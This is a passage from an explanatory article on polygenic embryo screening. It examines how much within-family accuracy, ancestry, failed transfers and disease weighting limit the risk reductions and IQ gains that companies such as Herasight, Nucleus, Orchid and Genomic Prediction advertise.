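| Cognitive ability, adults | Lin and colleagues | 0.30 | 0.15 | 51% |
| Reasoning test, UK adults | Herasight | 0.41 | 0.36 | 88% |
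| Cognitive tests, US children aged 9–10 | Herasight | 0.38 | 0.36 | 96% |

Chance explains some of the gap. Lin and colleagues had only about a thousand twin pairs with cognitive scores at each age, and given their standard errors, the adult ratio could be anywhere from about a quarter to three quarters. The American ratio in Herasight's study could be as low as 70%. But the UK Biobank estimate is fairly precise, and Lin and colleagues found low ratios at every age.

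Differences in score quality are a less likely explanation. Herasight also built a benchmark score from published data, mainly the same research that Lin and colleagues relied on, and reports that its effect also persisted within families. Differences between the samples seem more important. When Lin and colleagues adjusted for families' socioeconomic status, the average ratio across cognitive and educational traits rose from 57% to 78%, so much of the effect lost in sibling comparisons reflects class. UK Biobank volunteers are better educated than the average Briton, and a sample with less variation in family background would lose less of the effect and have a higher ratio. Herasight's researchers argue, however, that volunteering makes their within-family estimate too low. *Polygenic prediction of occupational status GWAS elucidates genetic and environmental interplay* complicates the sampling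 explanation, because it also used UK Biobank siblings and found that scores for occupational status lost more than half of their effect, with similar losses for education and income. Those outcomes, though, depend more directly on family background than reasoning test results do.

Herasight's score explains about 13% of the variation within families on the reasoning test. That test has only 13 questions, and people who take it twice often get different results. Its reliability is 0.607, so Herasight's researchers divide the effect by the square root of that number, which raises the share of variation explained to about 21%. This correction is standard, and it makes sense for parents who care about a child's ability rather than one noisy test score. But it assumes that the DNA score predicts general ability rather than a knack for that particular test. The researchers checked this assumption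 with other statistical models and got similar results.

Outsiders cannot check the score because the company has kept the algorithm and weights secret. All three of the journal's reviewers initially asked for the full details, and one recommended rejection when the company refused. The editor published the study but acknowledged in a note that nobody can independently verify how much variation the score explains.

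Herasight's disclosures show how many choices go into an "intelligence" score. Its researchers tried many ways of scoring each of 11 cognitive tasks and kept the version of each with the strongest genetic signal. They also trained a neural network to fill in missing test results from other information about the participants, including their jobs and social circumstances. The within-family tests used only real results, so these steps don't invalidate the ratio. Still, the company chose its definition of cognitive ability partly for how well DNA predicts it, and a parent may define intelligence differently.

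Radar Digital reports that Nucleus's newer model explains about 19% of cognitive variation within families, close to Herasight's corrected figure. According to InfoVaticana's *Nucleus, la empresa de embriones respaldada por el fondo de Thiel* (2026), the computational biologist Lior Pachter objects to the IQ gaps that Nucleus derives from the model because the calculation wrongly assumes that people do not choose partners of similar ability. Lin and colleagues cite a correlation of about 0.40 between spouses' cognitive ability. When similar people pair up, a larger share of genetic variation lies between families rather than among siblings, so a calculation that ignores this exaggerates how much embryos differ.

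Independent researchers have not yet tested the commercial scores, so predicted IQ differences between embryos could be too large by a factor of almost two. If the ratio from Lin and colleagues' adult twins applied to Herasight's score, a predicted gap of 10 points would shrink to about 6. Lin and colleagues object to calling the between-family part of a score "bias", because it helps to predict which children in a population will struggle with reading. That is a fair point about schools, but the between-family part doesn't help a couple choose between their own embryos.

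### Ancestry

Most participants in large association studies have European ancestry, and scores lose accuracy as the genetic distance from those participants grows. Many variants in a score are only markers for a nearby variant that affects the trait. In a population with a different history, the two may no longer occur together, and other variants that influence the trait there may be too rare among Europeans for the studies to detect.

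Herasight's researchers, summarizing estimates by Moore and colleagues, report that r² falls to about 79% of its European value in South Asians, 59% in East Asians and 28% in Nigerians. A Nigerian couple would therefore get a much weaker prediction for the same price. These scores are still better than older ones, and Moore and colleagues credit the improvement to functional annotation, which shifts weight from markers toward variants that probably cause the trait. Cordogan and colleagues report that their scores kept significant predictive power in non-European groups. "Significant" here means only that the scores predict better than chance, which a score can do even after losing most of its accuracy.

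Broader data make polygenic scores more accurate. After Orchid added a large Japanese biobank and other sources to the data for eight diseases, prediction among East Asians improved by 53.6%. Accuracy also varies among people of the same ancestry. Mostafavi and colleagues showed in *Variable prediction accuracy of polygenic scores within an ancestry group* that accuracy can depend on age, sex and socioeconomic status, even where genetic differences between these groups are negligible.

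### Reading DNA from a few cells

When a laboratory copies the DNA from an embryo biopsy, it sometimes misses one of the two versions of a variant. Laboratories correct for this with the parents' DNA. An embryo inherits long stretches of each parent's chromosomes intact, so software can work out which stretches the embryo received and fill in the missing letters. Herasight uses this approach to score embryos from the sparse data of a routine PGT-A test, without a special laboratory procedure.

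Treff, Eccles and colleagues (2019), in *Utility and First Clinical Application of Screening Embryos for Polygenic Disease Risk*, claimed that laboratories could already read embryos' DNA as accurately as adults'. Later researchers compared reconstructed embryo genomes with the DNA of the children who were born. For embryos sampled on day five, 99.0–99.4% of the relevant sites matched, and for day three, when the laboratory has even less material, 97.2–99.1% did. Scores from the biopsies agreed closely with the children's scores (r² = 0.947). Reading errors of that size would lower a diabetes score's r² from 0.21 to about 0.20. They affect a ranking of embryos somewhat more, because siblings' scores lie closer together, but they are still a small problem compared with everything the score leaves out.

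### Old data and future children

UK Biobank recruited middle-aged people, most of them born between the late 1930s and the 1960s. The weights therefore reflect how variants affected people who grew up with the food, smoking habits and medicine of those decades. A variant that raises the risk of diabetes by increasing appetite may matter less if most people take effective weight-loss drugs, and a variant that affects how the body handles a new pollutant would have no weight.

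Herasight's researchers tested whether the effect of their cognitive score depends on family circumstances. Among more than 5,000 American children of European ancestry, the effect did not vary significantly with parents' education, family income or conflict at home. This is some evidence that the score works similarly across present-day American families of that ancestry, but it doesn't show whether the score would work the same way under conditions that don't exist yet.

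Better data can fix much of the rest. Larger and more diverse studies will improve the weights and narrow the gap between ancestries. Association studies that compare relatives, such as *Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations*, estimate direct effects from the start, but they need very many families. Longer cognitive tests would make the disputed reliability correction less important, and independent access to the companies' weights could settle much of the argument over IQ. For some diseases, however, most of the easy gains have already been made. Cordogan and colleagues calculate that their scores for Alzheimer's, prostate cancer and type 2 diabetes already explain more than 75% of the heritability due to common variants. Most of the remaining genetic risk must come from rare variants, which require sequencing, and genetic data can't capture the nongenetic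 part of the risk.

Only following the children born after screening can show whether the predictions hold for them. Comparing them with other children would be misleading, because parents who can afford the test are richer than average and richer people tend to be healthier. A fair trial would have to give some couples a randomly chosen embryo. If selection lowered the risk of diabetes from 30% to 20%, about 300 children in each group would probably be enough to detect the difference. Recruiting them might take a few years, but the researchers would then have to wait until the children were about sixty. Clinics would have replaced the score long before then.

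## How much risk is removed by choosing among siblings

Nobody has observed how much lower the risk is for a child chosen from among embryos than for the child the couple would have had anyway, so researchers calculate the difference from the liability model. For type 2 diabetes, with the best current score and five embryos that would each become a baby if transferred, the calculated risk falls from 19.9% to about 10.4%. Most couples would get a smaller reduction because they have fewer usable embryos and some transfers fail.

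### The part of a score that siblings don't share

Researchers assume that liability, the unseen quantity behind disease risk, follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that people develop a disease when their liability exceeds a threshold. If 19.9% of people eventually develop type 2 diabetes, the threshold is 0.845 standard deviations above the average, because 19.9% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. For schizophrenia, which affects about 0.87% of people, the threshold is 2.378 standard deviations above the average.

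An embryo's liability has three parts:

liability = c + x + e

Here c is the average of the two parents' polygenic scores, x is the embryo's own deviation from that average, and e is everything the score misses, including unmeasured variants, diet and luck. Selection can work only on x, because all of a couple's embryos have the same c and nobody can know e when the embryos are a few days old.

The size of x follows from the variance of the scores, which is r² across the population. Averaging the scores of two unrelated parents halves the variance, so c has a variance of r²/2. Children's scores vary as much across the population as their parents' scores did, so the other r²/2 must come from x. This variation arises because each parent passes on one of their two versions of each variant at random. The scores of one couple's embryos therefore have a standard deviation of √(r²/2), or 71% of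 the standard deviation in the population. The spread is narrower if the parents are genetically alike for the trait.

The reduction in risk also depends on how far the best of several random draws tends to lie from the average. The lower of two draws from a bell curve is on average 0.56 standard deviations below the mean, the lowest of three 0.85, the lowest of five 1.16, and the lowest of ten 1.54. Going from one embryo to three therefore reduces risk more than going from three to ten.

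### Two diseases worked through

The prevalence and r² figures in both examples appear in *PEStimate* (Klausner, Revital and colleagues, 2026), which describes a free online calculator for embryo screening. For type 2 diabetes, r² is 0.21, so the standard deviation of x is √(0.21/2), or 0.324. The lowest of five draws is expected to fall 1.163 standard deviations below the mean, so children chosen for the lowest score among five potential births have an average liability 1.163 × 0.324 = 0.377 below the population's. Their liabilities also vary slightly less, with a standard deviation of 0.971, because selection always takes the low end of x. The threshold is therefore (0.845 + 0.377) / 0.971 = 1.259 standard deviations above their average, and about 10.4% of a bell curve lies beyond that point.

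For schizophrenia, r² is only 0.07. The standard deviation of x is 0.187, and the average fall in liability is 0.218. The threshold moves from 2.378 to 2.621 standard deviations above the average, and the risk falls from 0.87% to about 0.44%. (Both results treat the liability of the selected children as a bell curve, which is a close approximation.)

The relative reduction in risk is about half for both diabetes and schizophrenia. The absolute reduction is 9.5 percentage points for diabetes and 0.43 points for schizophrenia. About 11 families would have to choose by the diabetes score to avoid one case of diabetes, compared with about 230 families for one case of schizophrenia. A company could truthfully advertise that it halves the risk of schizophrenia, or that it raises the chance of having a child without schizophrenia from 99.1% to 99.6%.

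Those counts of families also leave out the burden of treatment for people who could conceive without IVF. In *Want a tall, smart child?* (2026), Polyakov, the medical director of a Melbourne fertility clinic, warns that couples who have IVF only to get the scores take on its known risks, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy and preterm birth, for an unproven benefit.

Ancestry also changes the result, but the benefit falls proportionally less than r² does because the shift in liability depends on the square root of r². If the diabetes score keeps 59% of its r² in East Asians, as Herasight's researchers report, choosing among five births lowers a 19.9% risk to about 12.4%. If it keeps 28%, their figure for Nigerians, the risk falls to about 14.6%. A Nigerian couple would therefore lose nearly three quarters of the r² but somewhat less than half of the absolute risk reduction.

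### What it means to halve a risk

A score explaining 7% of liability can halve a risk because most people with a disease are just beyond its threshold, where a small reduction in liability is enough to bring them back under it. Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues (2021), in *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy*, explain this with an example from intelligence. Suppose doctors call anyone with an IQ below 70 cognitively impaired. About a third of the people below that line have an IQ between 67.5 and 70, so raising everyone's IQ by 2.5 points would cut the number classed as impaired by about a third, though no one's abilities would have changed much.

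Whether avoiding a diagnosis makes someone much healthier depends on the disease. The Infinitesimal contrasts cancer, where cells either have become malignant or haven't, with severe obesity, defined as a body mass index (BMI) over 40. In its simulation, choosing among ten embryos cuts the risk of severe obesity by almost 45%, but lowers the average BMI by only about one point. A person whose BMI is 39.5 instead of 40.5 no longer counts as severely obese but has nearly all the same health problems.

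Schizophrenia may be the extreme end of a continuum, like obesity, rather than a distinct disease, like cancer. The Infinitesimal simulated replacing a person in the top 1% of liability with a sibling chosen by polygenic score, while keeping the environment the same. Most of the replacements who escaped the diagnosis were still in the top 5%, where the model places milder forms of illness. If psychiatric illness is a continuum, halving the risk of a diagnosis could mostly mean somewhat milder symptoms. That would still be worth having, but it's a smaller benefit than the percentage implies, and its apparent size depends on where psychiatrists set the threshold for diagnosis.

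### Choosing the lowest risk or avoiding the highest

Lencz and colleagues compared two ways a clinic can use a score. It can exclude embryos with very high scores, such as those in the top 2% of the population, and choose randomly among the rest, or it can transfer the embryo with the lowest score. With five potential births and an r² of 0.1 or less, excluding the top 2% lowered the relative risk by less than 10%. Choosing the lowest score lowered it by up to about 50% for diseases that affect no more than 5% of people.

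Excluding high-scoring embryos does so little because most people who develop a common disease have unremarkable scores, and most batches of five embryos contain none in the top 2%. Lowering the cutoff helps until the clinic counts somewhere between the top quarter and the top half of scores as high. Beyond that, more and more couples have no embryo below the cutoff, and under this rule the clinic then chooses among their embryos at random.

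Klausner and colleagues give an example for coronary artery disease, with a starting risk of 8.3%, an r² of 0.05 and two potential births. Excluding embryos in the top 10% of risk reduces the child's risk to 7.91%. Choosing the lower-scoring of the two instead would reduce it to about 6.9% by the bell-curve calculation, a drop more than three times as large.

The first published clinical case used exclusion, with a cutoff at the top 2%. Lencz and colleagues note that the couple decided not to transfer any embryos, even though some were in the normal range.

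Excluding embryos with high risk scores resembles older embryo testing because someone must first decide which risks are bad enough to count against an embryo. Choosing the embryo with the lowest score requires no such cutoff. Any difference in risk becomes a reason to prefer one embryo, even when all of them have ordinary risks. Most of the calculated benefit comes from choices of this kind, so a clinic that wanted to avoid only serious genetic risk would give up most of the benefit that companies advertise. Lencz and colleagues suggest that worries about eugenics may be stronger when parents choose the lowest score.

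### When transfers fail

In earlier calculations, Lencz and colleagues, among others, assumed that every transferred embryo would be born. In practice, clinics work down the ranking until a transfer succeeds, so the first child comes from the highest-ranked embryo capable of becoming a baby. A high score on an embryo that never implants provides no benefit, so the benefit of selection depends on the number of potential births.

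A patient with five euploid embryos, each with a 50% chance of birth, has 2.5 potential births on average. Putting 2.5 into the formula would still overstate the risk reduction, because the benefit rises steeply over the first few births and then flattens. Batches with fewer births than average therefore lose more benefit than batches with extra births gain. Klausner and colleagues prove that using the average never understates the relative risk reduction, and they find that the overstatement is substantial for averages up to about four or five births.

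The table applies their approach to the two diseases above, using the bell-curve approximation and counting only couples who have at least one child.

| | Type 2 diabetes | Schizophrenia |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without selection | 19.9% | 0.87% |
| Risk with five certain births | 10.4% | 0.44% |
| Risk with five embryos, each with a 50% chance of birth | 14.2% | 0.60% |
| Families per case avoided, five certain births | 11 | 230 |
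| Families per case avoided, five embryos at 50% | 18 | 370 |

Failed transfers remove about 40% of the absolute benefit in both cases. About one in six of these couples has only one embryo that could become a baby, so the ranking doesn't affect which child they have. Couples who want two children also get a smaller reduction in risk for the second. Even if all five embryos were certain to lead to a birth, the one ranked second for diabetes would have a risk of about 14.8%.

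According to Klausner and colleagues, the calculators offered by Genomic Prediction, Orchid and Herasight all overstate the benefit because they assume that a transferred embryo will be born. Genomic Prediction's calculator overstates it further because it compares unrelated people, whose scores differ more than siblings' do.

### Families with an affected relative

Couples with a disease in the family have more to gain in absolute terms, because about the same relative reduction applies to a higher starting risk. Lencz and colleagues considered the case where one parent has a disease that affects 5% of the population and the score has an r² of 0.1. They calculated that choosing among five births lowers the child's risk from 10.0% to 5.8%, almost to the level of the general population.

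Klausner and colleagues account for failed transfers in their examples. In one, a parent has schizophrenia, and the couple has four euploid embryos on average, each with a 50% chance of birth. Selection lowers the child's risk from 7.95% to 6.43%, so about 66 such families would have to use the score to avoid one case. In another, a couple already has a child with type 1 diabetes, and both parents have high polygenic scores for it. They have five euploid embryos, each also with a 50% chance of birth. Selection lowers the next child's risk from 4.45% to 2.24%, which avoids about one case for every 45 families.

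After selection, the child of a parent with schizophrenia still has more than seven times the population's risk. Klausner and colleagues put the heritability of schizophrenia at 81%, while the score explains 7% of liability, so the test misses most of the risk such a child may inherit. The type 1 diabetes score does better, partly because its r² is 0.25. A couple worried about a relative's illness needs to know the r² for that illness, since a high heritability doesn't mean the score can detect the inherited risk.

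### Height and intelligence

A continuous trait has no threshold, so the calculation is shorter:

gain = expected maximum × within-family effect × standard deviation of the trait / √2

Suppose a cognitive score explains 16% of the variation among unrelated people, close to what Herasight reports for its own score on a short reasoning test. Its population effect is the square root of 0.16, or 0.40. If 88% of that effect persists within families, as Herasight found in UK Biobank, the within-family effect is 0.352. The standard deviation of IQ is 15, so the best of five births would gain 1.163 × 0.352 × 15 / √2, or about 4.3 points over the average of the batch. The division by √2 reflects the narrower spread of scores among siblings. If only half of the effect persists, as among the adult twins in Lin and colleagues' study, the gain is about 2.5 points. Herasight's correction for the unreliability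 of the test would raise the 4.3 points to about 5.6. If only 50% of transfers led to a birth, the uncorrected gains of 4.3 and 2.5 points would fall to about 2.5 and 1.4.

The formula also comes close to the figures in Nucleus's advertising. With ten births and a score that explains 19% of the variation within families, the best embryo gains about 7 points over the average, and the gap between best and worst is about 14. The dispute over those figures is therefore more about the inputs than the arithmetic.

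Expected gains were smaller in 2019, when Karavani, Zuk and colleagues calculated in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* that choosing among five embryos would add about 2.5 IQ points, using a score that explained 4.3% of the variation in cognitive ability. The gain for height was about 2.5 centimeters. They made no deduction for accuracy lost within families, so their IQ figure is best compared with the 4.9 points that the newer score would give without a deduction. The newer score explains almost four times as much of the variation, which roughly doubles the gain.

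Adding more embryos helps much less than improving the scores used to choose among them. In simulations by The Infinitesimal, the best of ten embryos gained about ten months of schooling over a random one, and doubling that gain took a thousand embryos. The same blog estimated that choosing among ten embryos could add at most about 6 IQ points, based on an estimate that common variants explain 14% of the variation within families. Nucleus now reports a higher share. The older estimate may be too low, perhaps because noisy tests obscured part of the effect, or Nucleus's may be too high.

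An average gain of a few points is a poor guide to any one child's IQ. If siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, a child chosen for a 4.3-point gain would outscore a randomly chosen sibling only about 60% of the time. Karavani and colleagues also considered a possible future score that explains 15% of the variation, used alongside full knowledge of the rest of the child's genetic potential. For average parents choosing among ten embryos, the child's IQ would still have a 95% range of 88 to 125 and about a one-in-four chance of being below the population average.

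Selecting for one trait can also change others. The Infinitesimal calculates that using an ideal score for educational attainment to choose among ten embryos would raise the risk of bipolar disorder by a factor of about 1.4, because some of the same variants are associated with both. If the starting risk is 1%, that is about 4 extra cases per 1,000 children. Parents would not know about the increase unless they also looked at a bipolar score, and current scores would detect only part of it.

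### What researchers have tested

Karavani and colleagues tested parts of these calculations in 28 large families, with 3 to 20 adult children each, by treating the siblings as if they had been embryos from one IVF cycle. On average, the child with the highest score for height was taller than the others by about as much as the model predicted, which supports the formula for the average gain. In some families the advantage was as large as 10 centimeters. But couples who chose the top-scoring embryo would have had the tallest child in only 7 of the 28 families, and in 5 they would have had a child shorter than the siblings' average.

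For disease, Lencz and colleagues took the genomes of about 900 people with schizophrenia and 1,600 without it, paired them at random, and simulated the embryos each pair could have produced. Choosing the lowest-scoring of five embryos lowered the predicted risk of schizophrenia by about 45%, slightly less than the model predicted. The simulated siblings' scores varied a little less than the model assumes, which may explain the shortfall. The simulation is good evidence that the model describes inheritance correctly, but it can't establish that selection would prevent the predicted cases, because the simulated children's risks are calculated from the score itself.

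The most realistic data on embryos come from a fertility hospital in Changsha, China. In *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) first tested a breast cancer score in 74 women with the disease and 110 without, all from families in which one sister had it and another didn't. The score separated the two groups only modestly, with an AUC of 0.60. The odds of breast cancer were 4.07 times as high for women in the top 10% of scores as for the other women, but with so few participants the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.73 to 9.56.

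The researchers then calculated scores for 1,722 embryos from 310 past cycles in which couples had tested for a single-gene disorder. They compared the embryo ranked first by appearance with the one ranked first by breast cancer score. Choosing by score lowered the chosen embryo's average rank in the risk distribution by 12 percentile points among embryos free of the family's disorder, and by 10 points when the researchers also excluded embryos with abnormal chromosomes. If the score's reported odds ratio of 1.40 applies to each standard deviation, as is usual, moving from the 55th to the 45th percentile lowers the odds of breast cancer by about 8%. In most families, the embryo chosen by score was in the same broad risk group (high, intermediate or low) as the one chosen by appearance.

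These patients had unusually good prospects, averaging 3.1 transferable embryos per cycle. The hospital's patients who tested only for abnormal chromosomes averaged 1.7, and fewer than three in ten of their cycles produced three or more. The five-birth examples are therefore unrealistic for many IVF patients. The parents' own scores also mattered a great deal. When both parents were in the top fifth for breast cancer risk, 71% of their embryos were too, as the model predicts when c is high. Ranking such embryos can identify the one with the lowest risk, but its risk may still be well above average.

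Wang and colleagues measured a change in scores, but nobody has measured a change in disease. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, from the group behind several of these calculations, explains that researchers cannot experiment on embryos or wait for them to become adults. Lencz and colleagues add that collecting such data would be neither practical nor ethical. The ethical objection seems weaker, at least for couples already having IVF. Ordinary IVF care doesn't use polygenic scores, so a trial that chose some embryos without them would not deny anyone a proven treatment.

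The practical obstacle is harder to overcome, especially for rare diseases. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in schizophrenia from 0.87% to 0.44%, a trial would need about 5,500 children in each group, or roughly 15,000 if failed transfers reduced the benefit to the level in the table. It would have to follow them at least into their thirties, and the oldest children born after polygenic screening are still in primary school.

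## Combining many diseases into one score

A couple worried about a single disease can transfer the embryo with the lowest score for it. But most reports cover a dozen or more diseases, and the embryo with the lowest risk of breast cancer may have the highest risk of schizophrenia. The clinic still has to put one embryo first. In *Embryo Screening for Polygenic Disease Risk*, Tellier, Eccles and colleagues (2021) argue that doctors, genetic counselors and patients therefore need a "uni-dimensional ranking metric", or one number per embryo. Most of the team had ties to Genomic Prediction, which sells such a number as its embryo health score.

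A couple can sometimes rule out an embryo without a combined score. In a comment on *the practical guide to superbabies 3*, a guide for prospective parents on the web forum LessWrong, a reader points out that if one embryo is worse than another on everything the couple cares about, no set of priorities could make it the right choice. This helps only when the couple cares about very few diseases. If the risks are unrelated, a couple comparing five embryos on two diseases would have 2.3 embryos left on average. With eleven diseases, they would have only about a 1% chance of ruling out even one.

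### The published index

Treff, Eccles and colleagues (2020), in *Preimplantation Genetic Testing for Polygenic Disease Relative Risk Reduction*, published an early version of Genomic Prediction's health index, which adds up an embryo's predicted disease risks and weights each one by the harm the disease does:

index = l₁(p₁ − r₁) + l₂(p₂ − r₂) + … + lₙ(pₙ − rₙ)

For each disease, l is the number of years of life an average patient loses to it, p is the lifetime risk in the general population, and r is the embryo's predicted risk. An embryo with average risks has an index of zero, and a higher index is better. If a disease shortens the average patient's life by 10 years and an embryo's risk is 2 percentage points below average, that disease adds 0.2 years to the index. The population risk p sets the zero point, but it is the same for every embryo and cancels out when a clinic compares two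 of them, so the ranking depends only on l and r.

Predicted risk rises faster and faster as a polygenic score increases, so the index has a long tail on the bad side. A few embryos score far below average, while the best score only somewhat above it. Metacelsus, the prospective father who asked where the weights come from, saw this skew in the chart of possible scores for the couple's embryos.

Treff and colleagues included 11 diseases in their index: both types of diabetes, five cancers, coronary artery disease, heart attack, high cholesterol and hypertension. They tested it on 11,883 pairs of same-sex siblings in UK Biobank by picking the sibling with the better index from each pair. They reported that all 11 diseases were less common among the chosen siblings than they would be if siblings were picked at random. The evidence was very strong for heart disease, hypertension, high cholesterol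 and type 2 diabetes, but the differences for melanoma, testicular cancer and, in women, basal cell carcinoma (a common and rarely fatal skin cancer) could easily be due to chance. Although the paper's methods section calls the weights "quality-adjusted", they reflected only years of life lost, and the researchers listed quality of life as a future improvement.

### From 11 diseases to 20

Two years later, *Polygenic Health Index, General Health, and Pleiotropy* (Widen, Lello and colleagues, 2022) extended the index to 20 diseases, adding Alzheimer's, schizophrenia, depression, obesity, asthma, stroke, atrial fibrillation, gout and inflammatory bowel disease. Genomic Prediction employees were again among the researchers, as was Steve Hsu, one of the company's founders.

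The test of the new index used about 40,000 older UK Biobank participants whose data had not been used to build the scores. A computer sorted these people into random groups and picked the person with the highest index from each. With groups of five, the people picked had significantly lower rates of 15 of the 20 diseases than the whole test group. Their rates of coronary artery disease, heart attack and type 2 diabetes were more than 40% lower, and no disease was significantly more common.

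The researchers then expressed the benefit in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each of which is a year of healthy life lost to early death or illness. Compared with picking at random, picking the best of ten unrelated people saved about 4 DALYs, and the best of five about 3. They calculated these figures by assigning an assumed loss to each disease in people's medical records. Most of the participants, whose average age was 70, were still alive, so their full lifespans were not yet known.

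Selecting among embryos from one couple would gain less, because siblings' scores vary only about 71% as much as those of unrelated people. The gain of 4 DALYs would fall to about 2.8, and the gain of 3 to about 2.1. If half of all transfers failed, the gain from five embryos would probably fall to little more than one year.

Widen and colleagues also tested the index on 21,539 pairs of real siblings. The siblings with the better index had verifiably lower rates of many of the diseases, but the results for others were inconclusive. Basal cell carcinoma and gout were slightly more common in the siblings with the better index, but the differences were well within the margin of error. Among 969 sets of three siblings, only high cholesterol and obesity showed a statistically significant reduction. The results support the claim that the index works within families for common conditions, but they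 provide little evidence about rare ones such as schizophrenia.

### Trade-offs between diseases

Critics of polygenic embryo screening often warn that selecting against one disease could select for another. A single variant can affect several traits, which geneticists call pleiotropy, and may raise one risk while lowering another. If most variants did this, a health index would be nearly useless, because reductions in the risk of some diseases would largely be offset by increases in the risk of others.

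Widen and colleagues found little sign of trade-offs among their 20 diseases. Most pairs of polygenic scores were either unrelated or slightly positively correlated. One of the strongest correlations, about 0.22, was between coronary artery disease and high cholesterol. The diseases also tended to occur in the same people. For type 2 diabetes and coronary artery disease, choosing by the index lowered the rate of each about as much as choosing by its own score. They also checked 11 diseases outside the index, including lung cancer, lupus and osteoporosis, and found none that was significantly more common in people with a high index. Height, grip strength, lung capacity and a measure of intelligence had almost no relation to the index.

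One exception was inflammatory bowel disease, whose score was moderately negatively correlated with the scores for both types of diabetes, so embryos with a low risk of diabetes tend to have a somewhat higher risk of bowel disease. Diabetes and asthma have far more weight in the index, so they largely determine the ranking when the risks conflict. In the test, choosing by the index reduced inflammatory bowel disease much less than choosing by that disease's own score. A couple with a family history of bowel disease who chose by the index could therefore lose most of the protection they wanted.

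The claim of "no significant trade-offs" also applies only to the diseases tested. Jukarainen, Kiiskinen and colleagues (2022), in *Genetic risk factors have a substantial impact on healthy life years*, examined 30 polygenic scores and 80 diseases in Finnish data and found that the typical score was associated with 16 of the diseases. Many of these links are presumably helpful, since a score that predicts smoking also predicts the diseases smoking causes. But testing 20 diseases, or 31 with the extra ones, can't rule out a harmful link to something else. Such links do exist when parents select for traits as well as against diseases. For example, selecting for educational attainment is expected to increase bipolar disorder.

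### An invented example

Suppose a couple has two embryos, A and B, and cares only about heart disease and schizophrenia. The population risks are 8% for heart disease and 1% for schizophrenia. All the figures in this example are invented.

| | Embryo A | Embryo B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of heart disease | 6% | 9% |
| Risk of schizophrenia | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Index if heart disease costs 10 years and schizophrenia 15 | +0.125 | −0.025 |
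| Index if heart disease costs 8 years and schizophrenia 50 | −0.09 | +0.17 |

With the first set of weights, embryo A's index is 10 × (0.08 − 0.06) + 15 × (0.01 − 0.015) = 0.125 years, and embryo B's is 10 × (0.08 − 0.09) + 15 × (0.01 − 0.005) = −0.025 years. A scores higher by 0.15 years, or about eight weeks of life. With the second set, B scores higher by about three months.

If embryo A's risk of heart disease is 3 percentage points lower than embryo B's, and B's risk of schizophrenia is 1 point lower than A's, B gets the better combined score whenever one case of schizophrenia counts for more than three cases of heart disease. No genetic study can show whether it should count for that much. A parent who grew up with a brother who had schizophrenia might well think so, while one who lost a father to a heart attack at 45 might not.

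### The choices built into the weights

Widen and colleagues call their choice of diseases "partly idiosyncratic". They started with the diseases for which good polygenic scores existed and gave priority to those that cause the population to lose the most years of life. A disease without a usable score therefore has a weight of zero, however much suffering it causes, as does anything else missing from the formula. Tellier and colleagues say that the 11 diseases in the earlier version of the score were not "necessarily optimal".

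Some diseases also count more than once. Widen and colleagues left heart attack out when they measured the index's benefit, because it overlaps so much with coronary artery disease that including both would practically count the same disease twice. But they kept both in the index used for selection. Diabetes, high cholesterol and hypertension raise the same problem less obviously. They shorten lives partly by causing heart disease, so the years lost to them include some of the years lost to heart disease. The formula counts those years again for each disease, although a person can lose them only once.

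Common diseases contribute the most to the total calculated gain. Using the index to choose among five people lowered the rate of Alzheimer's by 31% and the rate of depression by 12%. But depression added about four times as much to the gain, mostly because it was about ten times as common in the test group.

Counting only years of life gives no weight to illness that doesn't kill. Basal cell carcinoma is on the list of 20 but has no weight in the index. Orchid's *A Reference for Disease Impact*, a guide for customers who want to compare diseases themselves, lists years of life lost for each condition the company screens for. It has no figure for celiac disease, childhood asthma, psoriasis, endometriosis, inflammatory bowel disease or rheumatoid arthritis. Parents who ranked embryos only by years of life lost would give no weight to decades of painful endometriosis. Jukarainen and colleagues,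 who count healthy years instead, estimate that people in the top tenth of scores for chronic pain lose 3.63 more healthy years than everyone else. The loss for people in the top tenth of scores for a short life is only slightly larger, at 3.81 years.

When Widen and colleagues measured the benefit in DALYs, they replaced the years of life lost with a broader weight:

weight = l + q × y

Here l is still the years lost to early death, y is the number of years between the average onset of the disease and the average age at death, and q is the disability weight, the fraction of each of those years that counts as lost. Suppose that in the invented example, people with schizophrenia die 15 years early after living with it for 40 years, and q is 0.7. Schizophrenia's weight in the score rises from 15 to 43. If people with heart disease die 10 years early after living with it for 10 years, and q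 is 0.1, its weight rises only from 10 to 11. Schizophrenia then counts almost four times as much as heart disease, which is enough to reverse the ranking and put embryo B first. Widen and colleagues used the DALY weights only to measure the benefit, and the index they used to choose embryos still counted only years of life.

Even the years of life lost depend on whose data a company uses. For type 1 diabetes, Orchid gives 12 years, from a Scottish study that also cites earlier estimates between 4 and 16.5. The lowest estimate came from the United States, whose data Orchid usually prefers, but the Scottish researchers had criticized the methods behind it. For bipolar disorder, Orchid uses an overall figure of 12.9 years, while regional estimates range from 12.1 in Europe to 29 in Africa, and the single American study found 21.7. Orchid's explanations are reasonable and unusually open, but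 they also show that a careful person could double or halve some of the weights without making a mistake. For breast and prostate cancer, Orchid gives the percentage of patients who die within five years, which a couple can't compare directly with years of life lost.

Health indexes also differ systematically by sex, because men and women get different diseases at different rates. Widen and colleagues calculated both a raw index and one adjusted for sex. If a couple has male and female embryos, a raw index partly ranks them by sex. One way to adjust is to compare each embryo with the average for its own sex, but that hides a real difference in predicted disease. The difference can also come from how people live. Jukarainen and colleagues found that a polygenic score for heavy drinking affected men's and women's relative risks similarly, but Finnish men as a group lose three times as many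 healthy years as women to substance use disorders. The same drinking-related variants would therefore count more heavily against a male embryo because of how Finnish men drink today.

### Diseases that medicine may soon treat

Metacelsus argues that some of today's weights are already out of date. Statins lower cholesterol, many good drugs control blood pressure, and GLP-1 drugs such as Ozempic have made type 2 diabetes a much smaller problem. They will probably be cheap by the time a child born now needs them.

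Possible future treatments could change how much each disease should count. Orchid puts the typical onset of schizophrenia at 25 and that of coronary artery disease at 68, with 14.5 and 8.4 years of life lost, so schizophrenia counts about 1.7 times as much. If each year brings a 2% chance (an invented figure) of a treatment that removes all the harm from a given disease, the chance that no such treatment has arrived is about 60% after 25 years and 25% after 68. The expected losses then fall to about 8.8 years for schizophrenia and 2.1 for heart disease, and schizophrenia counts about four times as much. In the invented example, this would be enough to put embryo B first.

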